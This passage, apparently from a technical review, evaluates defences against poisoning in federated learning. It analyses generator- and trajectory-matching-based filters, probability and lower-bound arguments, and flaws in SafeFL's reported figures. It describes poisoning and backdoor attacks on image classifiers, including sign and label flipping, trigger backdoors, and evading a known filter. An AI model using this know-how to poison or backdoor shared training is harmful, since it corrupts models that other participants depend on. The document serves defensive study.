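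All four attacks were untargeted, and malicious clients attacked whenever the server selected them:

- For random noise, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to their updates, and all sent the same result.
- For sign flipping, they reversed their updates and multiplied them by five.
- For label flipping, they shifted every label by one class, so that zeros became ones and ones became twos, and multiplied the resulting updates by four.
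- For inner product manipulation, they sent a scaled negative of the average honest update, or of their estimate of it.

The table gives the global model's test accuracy without an attack, then its lowest accuracy across the four attacks with 30% malicious clients. The geometric median, a common robust rule, picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Method | MNIST, alpha 100 | Fashion-MNIST, alpha 100 | CIFAR-10, alpha 100 | MNIST, alpha 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, alpha 0.1 | CIFAR-10, alpha 0.1 |
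|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.89 / 0.10 | 0.88 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.85 / 0.10 | 0.69 / 0.10 |
| Geometric median | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.89 / 0.10 | 0.89 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.86 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.10 |
| Generator, fixed threshold | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.62 / 0.54 | 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.29 / 0.24 |
| Generator, adaptive threshold | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.41 |
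| Generator, clustered | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.24 |

At an alpha of 100, where clients hold nearly the same mix of classes, the adaptive and clustered filters keep CIFAR-10 accuracy at 0.87 to 0.88 under every attack and reject all the malicious updates, to two decimal places. The results are almost as good at an alpha of 1, where the adaptive threshold keeps accuracy at 0.85 to 0.87.

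These attacks are easy to detect, though. Multiplying a reversed update by five damages a model so badly that almost any sensible test would catch it. The experiments also don't show how much worse the synthetic images are than a hundred real ones, because none of the competing methods used validation data.

The fixed threshold fails on CIFAR-10 even in this easy setting, accepting only 3% of honest updates under every attack and with no attack. Over 200 rounds, 3% amounts to six rounds' worth of updates, so the server may have accepted everything at the start and almost nothing afterwards. That would explain why accuracy always ended near 0.56. Zafar and colleagues conclude that a threshold suited to one dataset can be much too strict for another.

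### What a reference from earlier rounds adds

The collapse of the geometric median to 0.10 may seem surprising, since only 30% of the clients were malicious and the rule is supposed to tolerate anything below half. But that limit applies to the ten clients drawn in a given round, and a random draw can contain far more attackers than the population does. With 30 malicious clients among 100, the probability of drawing exactly $m$ of them is

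$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{30}{m}\binom{70}{10-m}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

The terms from $m = 5$ up add to 13.8%, so attackers make up at least half of the draw in about one round in seven. The terms from $m = 6$ up add to 3.9%, so attackers are a strict majority in about one round in 26. The next table extends this to 200 rounds. Its last two columns give the accuracy that Zafar and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 at an alpha of 100 under inner product manipulation, for the parameter-by-parameter median and for the adaptive threshold.

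| Malicious clients | Expected rounds with no attacker | Expected rounds with 5 or more | Expected rounds with 6 or more | Median | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 0.1 | under 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 19 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 5 | 27.7 | 7.8 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

The median works when attackers almost never make up half of the clients sampled in a round, and fails when they do so in about five rounds of a run. The pattern is the same on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. If six of ten sampled clients are attackers who send the same value for a parameter, that value is the median. If five are, the median falls between an honest value and the attackers' value, which they can make as extreme as they like.

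The global model can recover from a lost round. Under label flipping with 30% malicious clients, the median still reached 0.83 on CIFAR-10, presumably because later honest rounds corrected the model.

Other rules fail even sooner. With 30% malicious clients, Zafar and colleagues set the trimmed mean to discard the three highest and three lowest of the ten values. This is enough for the average round, which has three attackers, but 35% of rounds have four or more.

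Scoring on generated samples instead takes its reference from the global model, which many clients built over earlier rounds, so an attacker's score does not improve when more attackers are selected in the same round. If six malicious updates score 0.10 and four honest ones score 0.90, the mean is 0.42 and the adaptive threshold still separates the two groups. The clustered filter also succeeds because it keeps the highest-scoring group, however small. As long as honest updates score clearly higher, both rules fail only when all ten clients are malicious, which has a probability of about two in a million.

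Zafar and colleagues cite a lower bound for rules that combine updates without regard to who sent them. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the updates is malicious and $\rho^2$ bounds the squared distances between honest ones, the expected squared error is at least $\varepsilon\rho^2$, and it can grow without limit once $\varepsilon$ reaches one half. A server with a separate source of evidence can avoid this bound, but that evidence may be unreliable. For example, if attackers have gradually shifted the global model, the reference derived from it has shifted too.

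The random draws also explain why the adaptive threshold accepts a larger share of honest updates when there are more malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 at an alpha of 100, it accepts 60% of honest updates with no malicious clients, 83% with 10% malicious clients, about 92% with 20% and 96% with 30%. Suppose the filter accepts 60% of honest updates in rounds without an attacker and 97% in all other rounds. Weighting these two rates by the number of honest updates in each kind of round gives 83%, 93% and 96%. With 10% or 20% malicious clients, most of the rejected honest updates therefore come from rounds without an attacker.

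### Results when clients hold very different data

At an alpha of 0.1, the same filters can leave the model no more accurate than guessing, even without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the adaptive and clustered versions both end at 0.10 accuracy when there is no attack, while plain averaging reaches 0.85. The adaptive version also stays at 0.10 in eleven of the twelve attacked runs.

Zafar and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST results contradict their claims that the adaptive filters preserve high accuracy at this alpha and that robustness does not reduce performance when there are no attackers.

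The likely cause is that the filters reject honest clients. Without an attack, the adaptive threshold accepts only 36% of honest Fashion-MNIST updates and the clustered filter 26%. A client with only two or three kinds of clothing trains on them for ten passes, so its model gets worse at the other kinds and scores badly on a synthetic set that covers all ten classes. The biases of such models partly cancel when ten are averaged, but much less when only three or four are, and the next generator is then trained on the resulting lopsided model.

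The clustered results with attackers fit this explanation. Under inner product manipulation with 30% malicious clients, the filter accepted 97% of honest updates and the model reached 0.83, far better than with no attackers. The attackers probably formed the low-scoring group, which left the honest clients together in the other one.

It is less clear why this happens on Fashion-MNIST and not on CIFAR-10, where the adaptive threshold accepts 57% of honest updates without an attack and reaches 0.71. At an alpha of 100, even with 30% malicious clients, the adaptive threshold already accepted fewer honest updates on Fashion-MNIST (82% to 85%) than on the other two datasets (96% to 98%). Shirts, coats and pullovers look alike, which may make scores on those classes unstable.

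On very uneven data, CIFAR-10 is the method's best case. With 30% malicious clients, the adaptive threshold beat all six competing rules under each of the four attacks. Under inner product manipulation it reached 0.67, while every competitor ended at 0.10. Its lead under label flipping, 0.62 to 0.60, is too small to be meaningful. In the same results, the geometric median scored 0.61 without an attack and 0.67 with noise from 10% of the clients, so chance alone can move these figures by several points.

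On MNIST, the adaptive threshold copes with every attack except label flipping by 30% of the clients, where accuracy falls to 0.11, compared with 0.96 for the parameter-by-parameter median. The filter rejected 88% of the malicious updates in that test, but the server draws an average of three malicious clients per round, so about one malicious update gets through every three rounds, multiplied by four. Zafar and colleagues present the 88% rejection rate as a success.

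The failures begin between an alpha of 1 and 0.1, but the experiments test no values in that range. A server also cannot measure alpha directly, because it never sees how the classes are distributed across clients. It could track how many updates the filter rejects, but a high rejection rate might mean many attackers or honest clients with very uneven data.

### Cost

Training the generator adds the most computation. The server needs only the global model it has just sent out, so it can train the generator while the clients are training, and the work does not grow with the number of clients. Zafar and colleagues stop training the generator in each round once it has converged. On CIFAR-10, the number of steps falls as federated training progresses, quickly when data is spread almost evenly across clients (an alpha of 100) and more slowly when it is uneven. The extra computation is therefore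 greatest in early rounds and on uneven data, where the filter is also least reliable.

Early rounds have another problem because the global model starts with random weights. In the first round, the generator learns to produce images that an untrained network happens to assign to each label, and there is no reason to expect an honest client's model to assign the same labels.

### Backdoors and attackers who know the filter

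The threat model of Zafar and colleagues allows attackers to know which defence the server uses, but none of the four attacks exploits that knowledge. An attacker receives the global model like any other selected client, so it could train its own generator and add the images to its training data. Its update would then score well on similar samples while behaving harmfully on other inputs. *Using Generative Adversarial Networks to Detect Model Poisoning Attacks*, an earlier proposal by Zafar, Toor and Teixeira, sent the synthetic data to the clients so that they could check their own updates. Moving the test to the server stops clients from lying about the result, but they can still prepare for it. Zafar and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

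Zafar and colleagues also list backdoors among the attacks they did not investigate, but the first version of their paper, posted in March 2025, did include one. Malicious clients stamped a small pattern of horizontal lines on images of class 0 and relabelled them as class 2. The clients trained on these images alone for five passes, then on a mix of these and clean images for five more to restore normal accuracy.

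That version used the median score as an adaptive threshold. With 20% malicious clients and an alpha of 1, it rejected 99% of the backdoored updates on MNIST, but also 35% of the honest ones. On CIFAR-10 it rejected only 4% of the backdoored updates and 55% of the honest ones. A median threshold removes roughly the lower-scoring half of the updates, so the backdoored ones must usually have scored in the upper half, and the filter gave them more influence than plain averaging would have.

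Other GAN-based and synthetic-data defences do target backdoors. *Towards Mitigating Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* introduces ARMOR, a GAN-based detector designed to detect them, and Lancaster University's *Synthetic Data-Driven Conformity Scoring Framework for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports improvements against backdoors and manipulated gradients.

In the March 2025 version, Zafar and colleagues also varied the number of harmless rounds before the backdoor attack began. After 5 or 10 rounds, the attack success rate was 0.60 with both the median threshold and the clustered filter. After 100 rounds it fell to 0.20, which they attribute to the generator learning from a better global model. A real server cannot assume that its first 100 rounds will be free of attackers.

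## How can the history of the global model become a validation set?

Even in early rounds, when the global model is a poor guide, its changes from round to round can be informative because each change combines the effects of many clients' data. A server that has kept the first few global models can search for a small dataset that would have produced the same changes. This technique, called trajectory matching, comes from dataset distillation, which shrinks a large training set to a few examples that train a network about as well. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022) introduced it for data held in one place and notes that the distilled examples need not look realistic or come from the training set.

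### DynaFed

*DYNAFED* applies trajectory matching on a federated server to improve accuracy on non-IID data. The server runs ordinary federated averaging for $L$ rounds and stores every global model. It then creates a synthetic set of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The inputs start as random noise, and each label starts as an equal probability for every class. The server repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored model $w_t$ at random, along with the model $w_{t+s}$ from $s$ rounds later.
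2. It trains a copy of $w_t$ on the synthetic set for $s'$ steps, which gives $\tilde{w}$.
3. It measures the distance between $\tilde{w}$ and $w_{t+s}$.
4. It differentiates back through the training steps to find how each pixel and label affected that distance, and adjusts them to reduce it.

In symbols, with $A$ for the training procedure and $d$ for the distance, the server solves

$$\min_{X, Y}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\, d(\tilde{w},\, w_{t+s}) \,\big], \qquad \tilde{w} = A(X, Y, w_t, s')$$

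The DynaFed experiments used 80 clients, 32 of them in each round. The server stored the first 20 global models and matched models five rounds apart to make 150 samples, which took about an hour on one GPU. In every later round, it fine-tuned the averaged model on those samples. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet alpha of 0.01, this raised accuracy from 39.3% to 65.5%, while the best competing method reached 50.5%. At an alpha of 0.16, accuracy rose by only five points, from 69.7% to 74.7%. At the lower alpha, DynaFed reached 45% accuracy in 22 rounds, almost as soon as the samples were made, while plain averaging took 132.

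The samples evidently contain information about many clients' data, although they look like unrecognisable patterns. After averaging, the global model had a high loss on some clients' examples, and fine-tuning on the samples reduced the loss for all three clients that *DYNAFED* tracked. Training on the samples also reproduced the recorded path better than training on real data did. The resulting model ended about half as far from its target, in cosine distance, as one trained on an equal number of real images.

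All the clients in these experiments were honest, and the server used the samples for training, not for scoring.

### A path with one parameter

A very small model shows what the history can add to a single snapshot. Suppose the global model predicts $y$ as $wx$, with one parameter $w$, and the loss on a record is $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent gives

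$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 0.1\,(w x^2 - xy)$$

The server has stored the models 0, 0.5 and 0.9 and looks for one synthetic pair $(x, y)$ that reproduces them. The step from 0 to 0.5 requires $0.1\,xy = 0.5$, so $xy = 5$. The step from 0.5 to 0.9 then requires $0.5 - 0.1\,(0.5x^2 - 5) = 0.9$, so $x^2 = 2$. The pair is about (1.41, 3.54).

Suppose the clients' real records produced this path, with each client taking one step per round. The server averages their steps, so $x^2$ and $xy$ in the formula become averages over all the records. We can work out from the history that these averages are 2 and 5, but not which records they came from. The records (1, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 4) give this path, and so do (1, 7), (1, 0) and (2, 4).

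The averages are enough for scoring here. The loss of any model $w$ on the synthetic pair is $(w - 2.5)^2$. Its average loss is $(w - 2.5)^2 + 0.58$ on the first set of real records and $(w - 2.5)^2 + 4.58$ on the second. These losses differ only by constants, so the synthetic pair ranks all models exactly as either set of real records does.

A single snapshot of the global model would not be enough to distinguish an honest update from a reversed one. An honest client that takes one more step on similar data returns 1.22, and an attacker that reverses the step returns 0.58. On the synthetic pair, the honest model has a loss of 1.64 and the reversed one 3.69. If the server had only the last model, 0.9, inverting it could give a pair such as (1, 0.9), whose label is the model's own prediction. Both updates would then have a loss of 0.05, and a client that returned the global model unchanged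 would have a loss of zero.

The history still can't reveal properties of the data that didn't affect the updates. In the earlier example, the classifier has weights $(2, 0)$ and the second feature averages 5 in both classes. If the classes are equally large and mirror each other in the first feature, their effects on the second weight cancel and it stays at 0 throughout training. Synthetic samples with zeros in the second feature would reproduce the whole history of weights and again fail to detect the malicious update to $(2, 3)$.

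### From one parameter to a network

In the regression example, two steps determine the entire loss function. A deep network's loss is more complex, so from a synthetic set that reproduces the path, the server learns mainly how the loss behaves near the recorded models. The convergence proof in *DYNAFED* assumes that the gradient on the synthetic data stays close to the gradient on the real data. This is plausible along the recorded path but less certain for a malicious update far from it. To score updates, though, the server only needs the synthetic loss to be higher for malicious models than for honest ones.

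Researchers who distil a central dataset also have better training paths to match. They can train many networks on the real data and match all of the runs, whereas a federated server has one run, which depends on how the clients trained. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes two ways to deal with unstable paths. One regularises the original training to make it less sensitive, which in a federation would mean changing how clients train. The other replaces a zigzag path with a straight one, which a server could do with the models it has already stored.

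### SafeFL

SafeFL, the method of Dou and colleagues, uses trajectory matching to build a validation set. Because the set comes from the first rounds, an attacker who is active from the start could distort it. *FedFG* (2026) warns that filters whose generator depends on an unpoisoned global model may fail under such early attacks, and the same concern applies to a stored history. SafeFL therefore filters the early updates by another method before it has any samples:

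1. In each of the first 25 rounds (30 on the two hardest datasets), the server groups the clients' models with k-means and averages only the largest group. It stores the resulting global models.
2. At the end of this phase, it builds 100 synthetic samples by matching stored models 15 rounds apart. It adjusts the samples 5,000 to 10,000 times, depending on the dataset.
3. In every later round, it computes each returned model's loss on those samples and rejects the suspicious ones.

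The server never updates the 100 reference samples, even if training continues for another 2,000 rounds. The last step has two versions. SafeFL-ML accepts models whose loss is at or below the median and gives more weight to those with lower losses. SafeFL-CL groups the losses with the mean-shift algorithm and accepts the largest group. Unlike k-means, mean-shift does not require the number of groups in advance, so SafeFL-CL can accept every client if all losses are similar.

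Both clustering steps need more than an honest majority. Suppose 60 honest clients fall into groups of 25, 20 and 15 because their data differ, while 40 attackers send nearly identical models. The attackers then form the largest group. The clustered filter of Zafar and colleagues avoids this problem when it has a trustworthy reference, because it selects groups by score instead of size.

The matching objective in SafeFL is the squared distance $\|\tilde{w} - w_{t+s}\|^2$. Trajectory matching usually divides this by the distance that the real model travelled, as in *Contrastive Learning-Enhanced Trajectory Matching for Small-Scale Dataset Distillation* (2025):

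$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|\tilde{w} - w_{t+s}\|^2}{\|w_t - w_{t+s}\|^2}$$

Suppose the global model moves a distance of 10 in one stretch of training and 1 in another, and the synthetic set misses the target by a tenth of the distance each time. The squared errors are then 1 and 0.01, so the search concentrates on the first stretch unless each error is divided by the squared distance, which makes both 0.01. SafeFL's version omits this division. Since models usually change fastest at the start, it probably gives most weight to the first rounds, when the global model has learned least.

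Those rounds contain little training because, as Dou and colleagues describe the procedure, each client takes a single gradient step per round. The samples for CIFAR-10 therefore reflect 25 steps out of 1,500. The number of samples is fixed at 100, which gives ten per class on CIFAR-10 but only one for every two of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes. The labels are adjustable and can spread their probability over several classes, which may help.

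### Detection and accuracy

Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on five image datasets. Besides CIFAR-10, MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, they used STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters in 62 classes. By default, 30% of the clients were malicious, and every client took part in every round. The attacks included:

- the Trim attack, an untargeted attack built against the trimmed mean,
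- the Scaling attack, in which clients train a backdoor and multiply their updates,
- the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits the trigger into four parts and gives each part to a different group of clients,
- two mixtures, in which half of the attackers used DBA and the other half used Trim or Scaling.

Among the competing methods, FLTrust and FedREDefense are especially relevant. FLTrust uses a real, clean root dataset. FedREDefense distils a small synthetic dataset from each client's update and flags clients whose updates it cannot reproduce well.

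The main measure is detection accuracy, the share of clients that the server classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, SafeFL-CL scored 0.96 to 1.00 across these five attacks, and 0.95 against an attacker who knew the defence. SafeFL-ML scored 0.90 to 0.95 across the five, FLTrust 0.75 to 0.88 and FedREDefense 0.75 to 0.87. Because 70% of the clients are honest, a filter that accepted everyone would score 0.70, and some of the competitors did little better than that.

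The next table gives results for all five datasets under Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack designed to last after the attackers stop. Each cell shows detection accuracy, then the final model's accuracy on clean test images, then the attack success rate.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | FEMNIST | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 0.72 / 0.78 / 0.57 | 0.74 / 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.82 / 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.86 / 0.47 / 0.19 |
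| FedREDefense | 0.87 / 0.80 / 0.27 | 0.80 / 0.95 / 0.17 | 0.94 / 0.63 / 0.29 | 0.80 / 0.51 / 0.22 | 0.82 / 0.47 / 0.38 |
| SafeFL-ML | 0.92 / 0.82 / 0.04 | 0.91 / 0.98 / 0.08 | 0.92 / 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.93 / 0.54 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.50 / 0.10 |
| SafeFL-CL | 0.96 / 0.83 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.68 / 0.11 | 0.98 / 0.53 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.53 / 0.05 |

The methods differ much more in attack success than in clean accuracy. The untargeted Trim attack aims to lower clean accuracy, and under it SafeFL-CL lost at most three points compared with training without an attack. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for FLTrust and 0.69 for FedREDefense.

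SafeFL protects a federation better with synthetic samples from 25 early steps than FLTrust does with real, clean data. This doesn't quite establish that the synthetic samples are better, because the two methods also use different rules. FLTrust compares the directions of updates, while SafeFL compares losses. Running SafeFL's filter on 100 real images would have separated the effect of the data from that of the rule. FLTrust also does much worse in Dou and colleagues' tests than in its original evaluation. Under the Scaling attack, they report an attack success rate of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on Tiny-ImageNet. Cao and colleagues had measured at most 0.03 for such an attack, though with 20% malicious clients instead of 30%.

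### Figures that do not fit the method

The results for SafeFL-ML cannot come from the rule in the paper. The rule splits the clients at the median, so the server flags about half of them in each round, as Dou and colleagues state. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server catches them all, it must also flag about 20 of the 70 honest clients, or 29%.

If a share $m \le 0.5$ of the clients is malicious, detection accuracy can therefore be at most $0.5 + m$. The table compares this limit with the figures for SafeFL-ML on CIFAR-10 under the Trim attack.

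| Malicious clients | Highest possible detection accuracy | Reported detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.97 |

All five reported figures are above the limit. The first 25 rounds, which use clustering instead of the median, do not explain the difference. Even perfect detection in those rounds would only raise the average over 1,500 rounds from 0.800 to 0.803. The experiments probably used a more lenient cutoff than the median, but neither the later sections nor the appendices mention one.

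The error rates have a different problem. Dou and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of honest clients that the server flags, and the false negative rate as the share of malicious clients that it misses. For SafeFL-ML on CIFAR-10 under Neurotoxin, they give these as 0.15 and 0.05. With 70% honest clients, the detection accuracy should then be

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.15 - 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.88$$

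The reported accuracy is 0.92, which the formula gives when the two rates are swapped. Swapping the rates also fits FLTrust's results under another backdoor attack, where the accuracy is 0.70 and the rates are 0.49 and 0.22. The published precision and recall also use honest clients as the positive class, so a "false positive" in the tables is a malicious client that the server accepted.

FLTrust actually accepted about half of the malicious clients. Dou and colleagues criticise it for a false positive rate of 0.49, which under their definition would mean that it rejected about half of the honest ones. In the Neurotoxin example, SafeFL-ML missed 15% of the malicious clients and supposedly flagged only 5% of the honest ones. A true median rule that missed as many malicious clients would have flagged 35% of the honest ones.

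The formula for SafeFL-ML's weights contains another error. It divides the inverse of each accepted client's loss by the sum of the inverses for all clients, including rejected ones. For four clients with losses of 1, 2, 4 and 4, the server accepts the first two and gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.25. These add to 0.75, so the weighted average would shrink every parameter by about a quarter each round. A model could hardly reach the reported accuracies with this shrinkage, so the code presumably divides by the sum for accepted clients only.

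Some results also appear twice. In the tests with different numbers of clients, 44 of the 45 figures for the Scaling+DBA mixture are the same as those for the Trim+DBA mixture. For the Scaling attack, SafeFL-ML's scores with 60 to 150 clients match, in the same order, its scores with 0% to 40% malicious clients. As a result, the experiment with 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, has two different scores, 0.94 and 0.91.

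SafeFL-CL's main results are consistent with its stated rule and are the better evidence for the method. But they come from the same set of experiments, so an independent replication would be more useful than more precise figures.

### What detection depends on

The choice of clustering algorithm can matter as much as the choice of defence. Under the Trim attack on CIFAR-10, SafeFL-CL classified every client correctly when it used k-means in the early rounds and mean-shift for the losses. Replacing mean-shift with DBSCAN reduced detection accuracy to 0.70, no better than accepting every client. When Dou and colleagues instead replaced k-means with mean-shift in the early rounds, accuracy fell to 0.79, and under DBA it fell from 1.00 to 0.72. This second change directly affects only the first 25 rounds, but its effects last through the rest of training because the samples are frozen.

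Detection improved with the length of the history up to about 25 rounds and then levelled off. It also improved with more samples. Under the Trim+DBA mixture, SafeFL-CL's detection accuracy rose from 0.72 with 10 samples to 0.98 with 150. A larger set of samples may also require a longer history. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023) found that as the number of images per class grew, matching late training became beneficial while matching early training tended to do harm. But waiting for later rounds would leave the federation without its loss filter for longer.

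SafeFL appears to cope well with non-IID data. With only three classes per client, SafeFL-CL still scored 0.96 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 under the five attacks. The generator-based filter of Zafar and colleagues, however, rejected most honest clients on very uneven Fashion-MNIST data. The amount of local training probably explains much of this difference. Zafar and colleagues' clients made ten passes over their own data in each round, while SafeFL's clients take one step and stay close to the global model, so honest clients' losses remain similar even when their data differ.

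Most real federations train for longer between rounds to reduce communication. Trajectory matching seems to tolerate this. With ten local passes per round and an alpha of 0.01, DynaFed reached 59.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.9% for plain averaging. Neither set of experiments tests whether honest clients' losses on the samples would still be similar enough to form one group.

### Cost

SafeFL builds the samples once, rather than training a new generator in every round. For CIFAR-10, it adjusts them 5,000 times, and each adjustment involves 15 training steps, for a total of 75,000 steps plus the computation needed to differentiate back through them. It then scores each update by computing its loss on 100 small inputs. Dou and colleagues report only a modest increase in total running time over plain averaging. They report the longest running time for FedREDefense, which distils data for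 each client separately.

SafeFL's reported storage requirements are harder to understand: 7.96 GB of extra space on MNIST and up to 22.40 GB on the other datasets. The MNIST network has fewer than 30,000 parameters, so 25 copies at four bytes per parameter take less than 3 MB. The published figures must include something besides the stored models, perhaps the memory used to differentiate through the training steps.

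## Can a poisoned model judge new updates?

In Zafar and colleagues' method, the server generates images from a global model built from the clients' updates, though they call the images a "trusted reference" and describe them as independent of the clients' data. If some of the updates were malicious, attackers helped to set the standard by which the server judges new updates. SafeFL has the same problem because its samples come from a sequence of global models.

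If most of the clients that trained the model were honest, its samples can still expose an attack that starts later. They are much less effective against attackers who took part from the start or who change the model gradually.

### What a score depends on

Let $U_s$ be all the updates that the server receives in round $s$. The server's aggregation rule $A$ turns the updates from earlier rounds into the global model $w_t$. The reconstruction method $S$ turns that model, or the whole sequence of models, into the samples $D_t$:

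$$w_t = A(U_0, \dots, U_{t-1};\ r), \qquad D_t = S(w_0, \dots, w_t;\ r)$$

The seed $r$ stands for everything random, including the initial weights and the generator's noise. The score of a new update $u$ therefore depends only on $u$, the earlier updates and $r$. The seed is unrelated to the clients' data or honesty, so any information the score contains about either comes from the updates.

A median of the updates has the same limitation, so reconstruction is no worse in this respect than ordinary robust aggregation. But unlike FLTrust's real root dataset, the reconstructed samples are not independent evidence. UniDFKD is a partial exception because it uses a language model's descriptions of the classes, which come from outside the federation.

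### Swapping honest and malicious clients

Suppose 100 clients train a model to sort photographs of machine parts into "sound" and "faulty". Clients 1 to 50 label parts with a dark patch as faulty, while clients 51 to 100 label them as sound. Either group could be honest while the other has swapped its labels on purpose.

Every client trains in the ordinary way on the data it has, so it sends the same updates in both cases. With the same seed, the server gets the same global models, samples and scores. A filter that rejects clients 51 to 100 is right in the first case and rejects every honest client in the second. Better inversion or more rounds of training will not help, because they only process the same updates further.

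The resulting error can be as large as the attackers like. Suppose the model only estimates an average, and half the clients hold the value 0 while the other half hold 10. Either half could be the attackers, and any answer the server gives is wrong by at least 5 in one of those two cases. If the second half hold 1,000, it is wrong by at least 500. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same point about a single dataset. If half of the points are fake and differ from the real ones only by a shifted mean, nothing in the data shows which half is real.

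This argument covers only attackers who behave like honest clients with different data. A client that reverses its update and multiplies it by five does not behave this way, and the server may catch it without any reference data. Charikar and colleagues observe that fake data with a large effect on the answer also look different from the real data, so an algorithm can separate them.

Attackers can also copy an honest client's update, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) call the mimic attack in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. The copy gets the same score as the original on any validation set, even one made of real data. In their test on non-IID MNIST, 5 of 25 clients copied an honest one. Plain averaging still reached 92.7% accuracy, but Krum fell to 37.3% and the parameter-by-parameter median to 64.3%. The copies lowered accuracy mainly by making one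 client's unusual data look typical.

### When fewer than half are malicious

The same swap works with smaller groups, though it does less damage. Suppose 30 clients hold the value 1 and 70 hold 0. If the 30 clients holding 1 are malicious, the honest average is 0. If they are honest and 30 of the clients holding 0 are malicious, the honest average is 30/70, or about 0.43. The server receives the same values in both cases, so its answer is off by at least 0.21 in at least one of them.

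Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use two such scenarios to prove a general limit. They measure how much the honest clients differ by comparing each client's gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_i$ with the average honest gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_H$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_i - \nabla \mathcal{L}_H\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\, \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H\|^2$$

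Here $H$ is the set of honest clients. $G$ limits how much they disagree at the best model, and $B$ limits how quickly the disagreement grows away from it. If a share $\delta$ of the clients is malicious, a training method can guarantee a bounded error only if

$$\delta < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}, \qquad \text{and then the error is at least} \quad \frac{\delta\, G^2}{8\mu\, \big(1 - 2\delta - B^2\delta\big)}$$

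where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If $B$ is zero, the limit is the familiar one half. If $B^2$ is 1, it drops to one third, and if $B^2$ is 4/3, then 30% malicious clients are already too many. The reason is that some honest clients have data that hardly constrain the model. In the proof, a middle group of clients is honest in both scenarios but has almost flat losses. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, the 40 in the middle then barely affect the result, which leaves 30 clients against 30.

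More training does not remove this error. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a similar lower bound that holds however long training runs. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves its bound by constructing two problems that have different best models but give the server the same aggregate under a robust rule. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) extends such a bound to training with momentum, in which clients send running averages of their gradients.

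These are worst cases, and large networks may do better. If one model can fit every honest client's data, the honest gradients all shrink to zero as training approaches that model, which makes an attack easier to detect late in training. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the true optimum if there are few enough attackers. One model could plausibly fit digits written by different people, but no model can fit the machine parts data, because it would have to satisfy both meanings of the dark patch.

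### Do generated samples avoid these limits?

Zafar and colleagues say their method avoids the lower bounds on robust aggregation. It does avoid the limit on what a server can learn from a single round, because the global model also reflects earlier rounds.

Another bound they cite is harder to avoid. It comes from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) and applies to any method where shuffling the clients' names within each round doesn't change the result. This includes the generator-based filter, which scores each update without regard to the sender and keeps no record of a client's earlier scores. It also includes SafeFL's filter, which doesn't track clients either.

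Knowing which client sent each update can help a server distinguish an attack from noise. Suppose 100 honest clients compute noisy gradients that are 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, so the true average is 0.2. Alternatively, suppose 20 of the 100 clients are attackers who always send 1, while the honest clients always send 0. In any single round, the server receives about 20 ones in both cases. Over ten rounds, a server that tracks its clients can tell the cases apart, because the ones come from changing clients in the first case and from the same 20 in the second.

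Tracking clients across rounds requires attackers to keep their identities. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that rules without history can in theory tolerate attackers who change identity between rounds, whereas rules with history cannot. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) adds that a client's record can mislead the server if the client changes from malicious to honest. Tracking is also slow when the server selects only ten of 100 clients per round, since each client then appears about once in ten rounds.

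### Choosing between candidate models

Even when most of the data are fake, a server may be able to narrow the answer down to a short list. In what Charikar and colleagues call list-decodable learning, an algorithm returns several answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be nearly right. The server can then use a few verified examples to choose among them. Charikar and colleagues expect on the order of $\log m$ examples to be enough for $m$ candidates. But the final choice can be no better than the best answer on the list, and earlier algorithms produced lists of low accuracy, according to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025).

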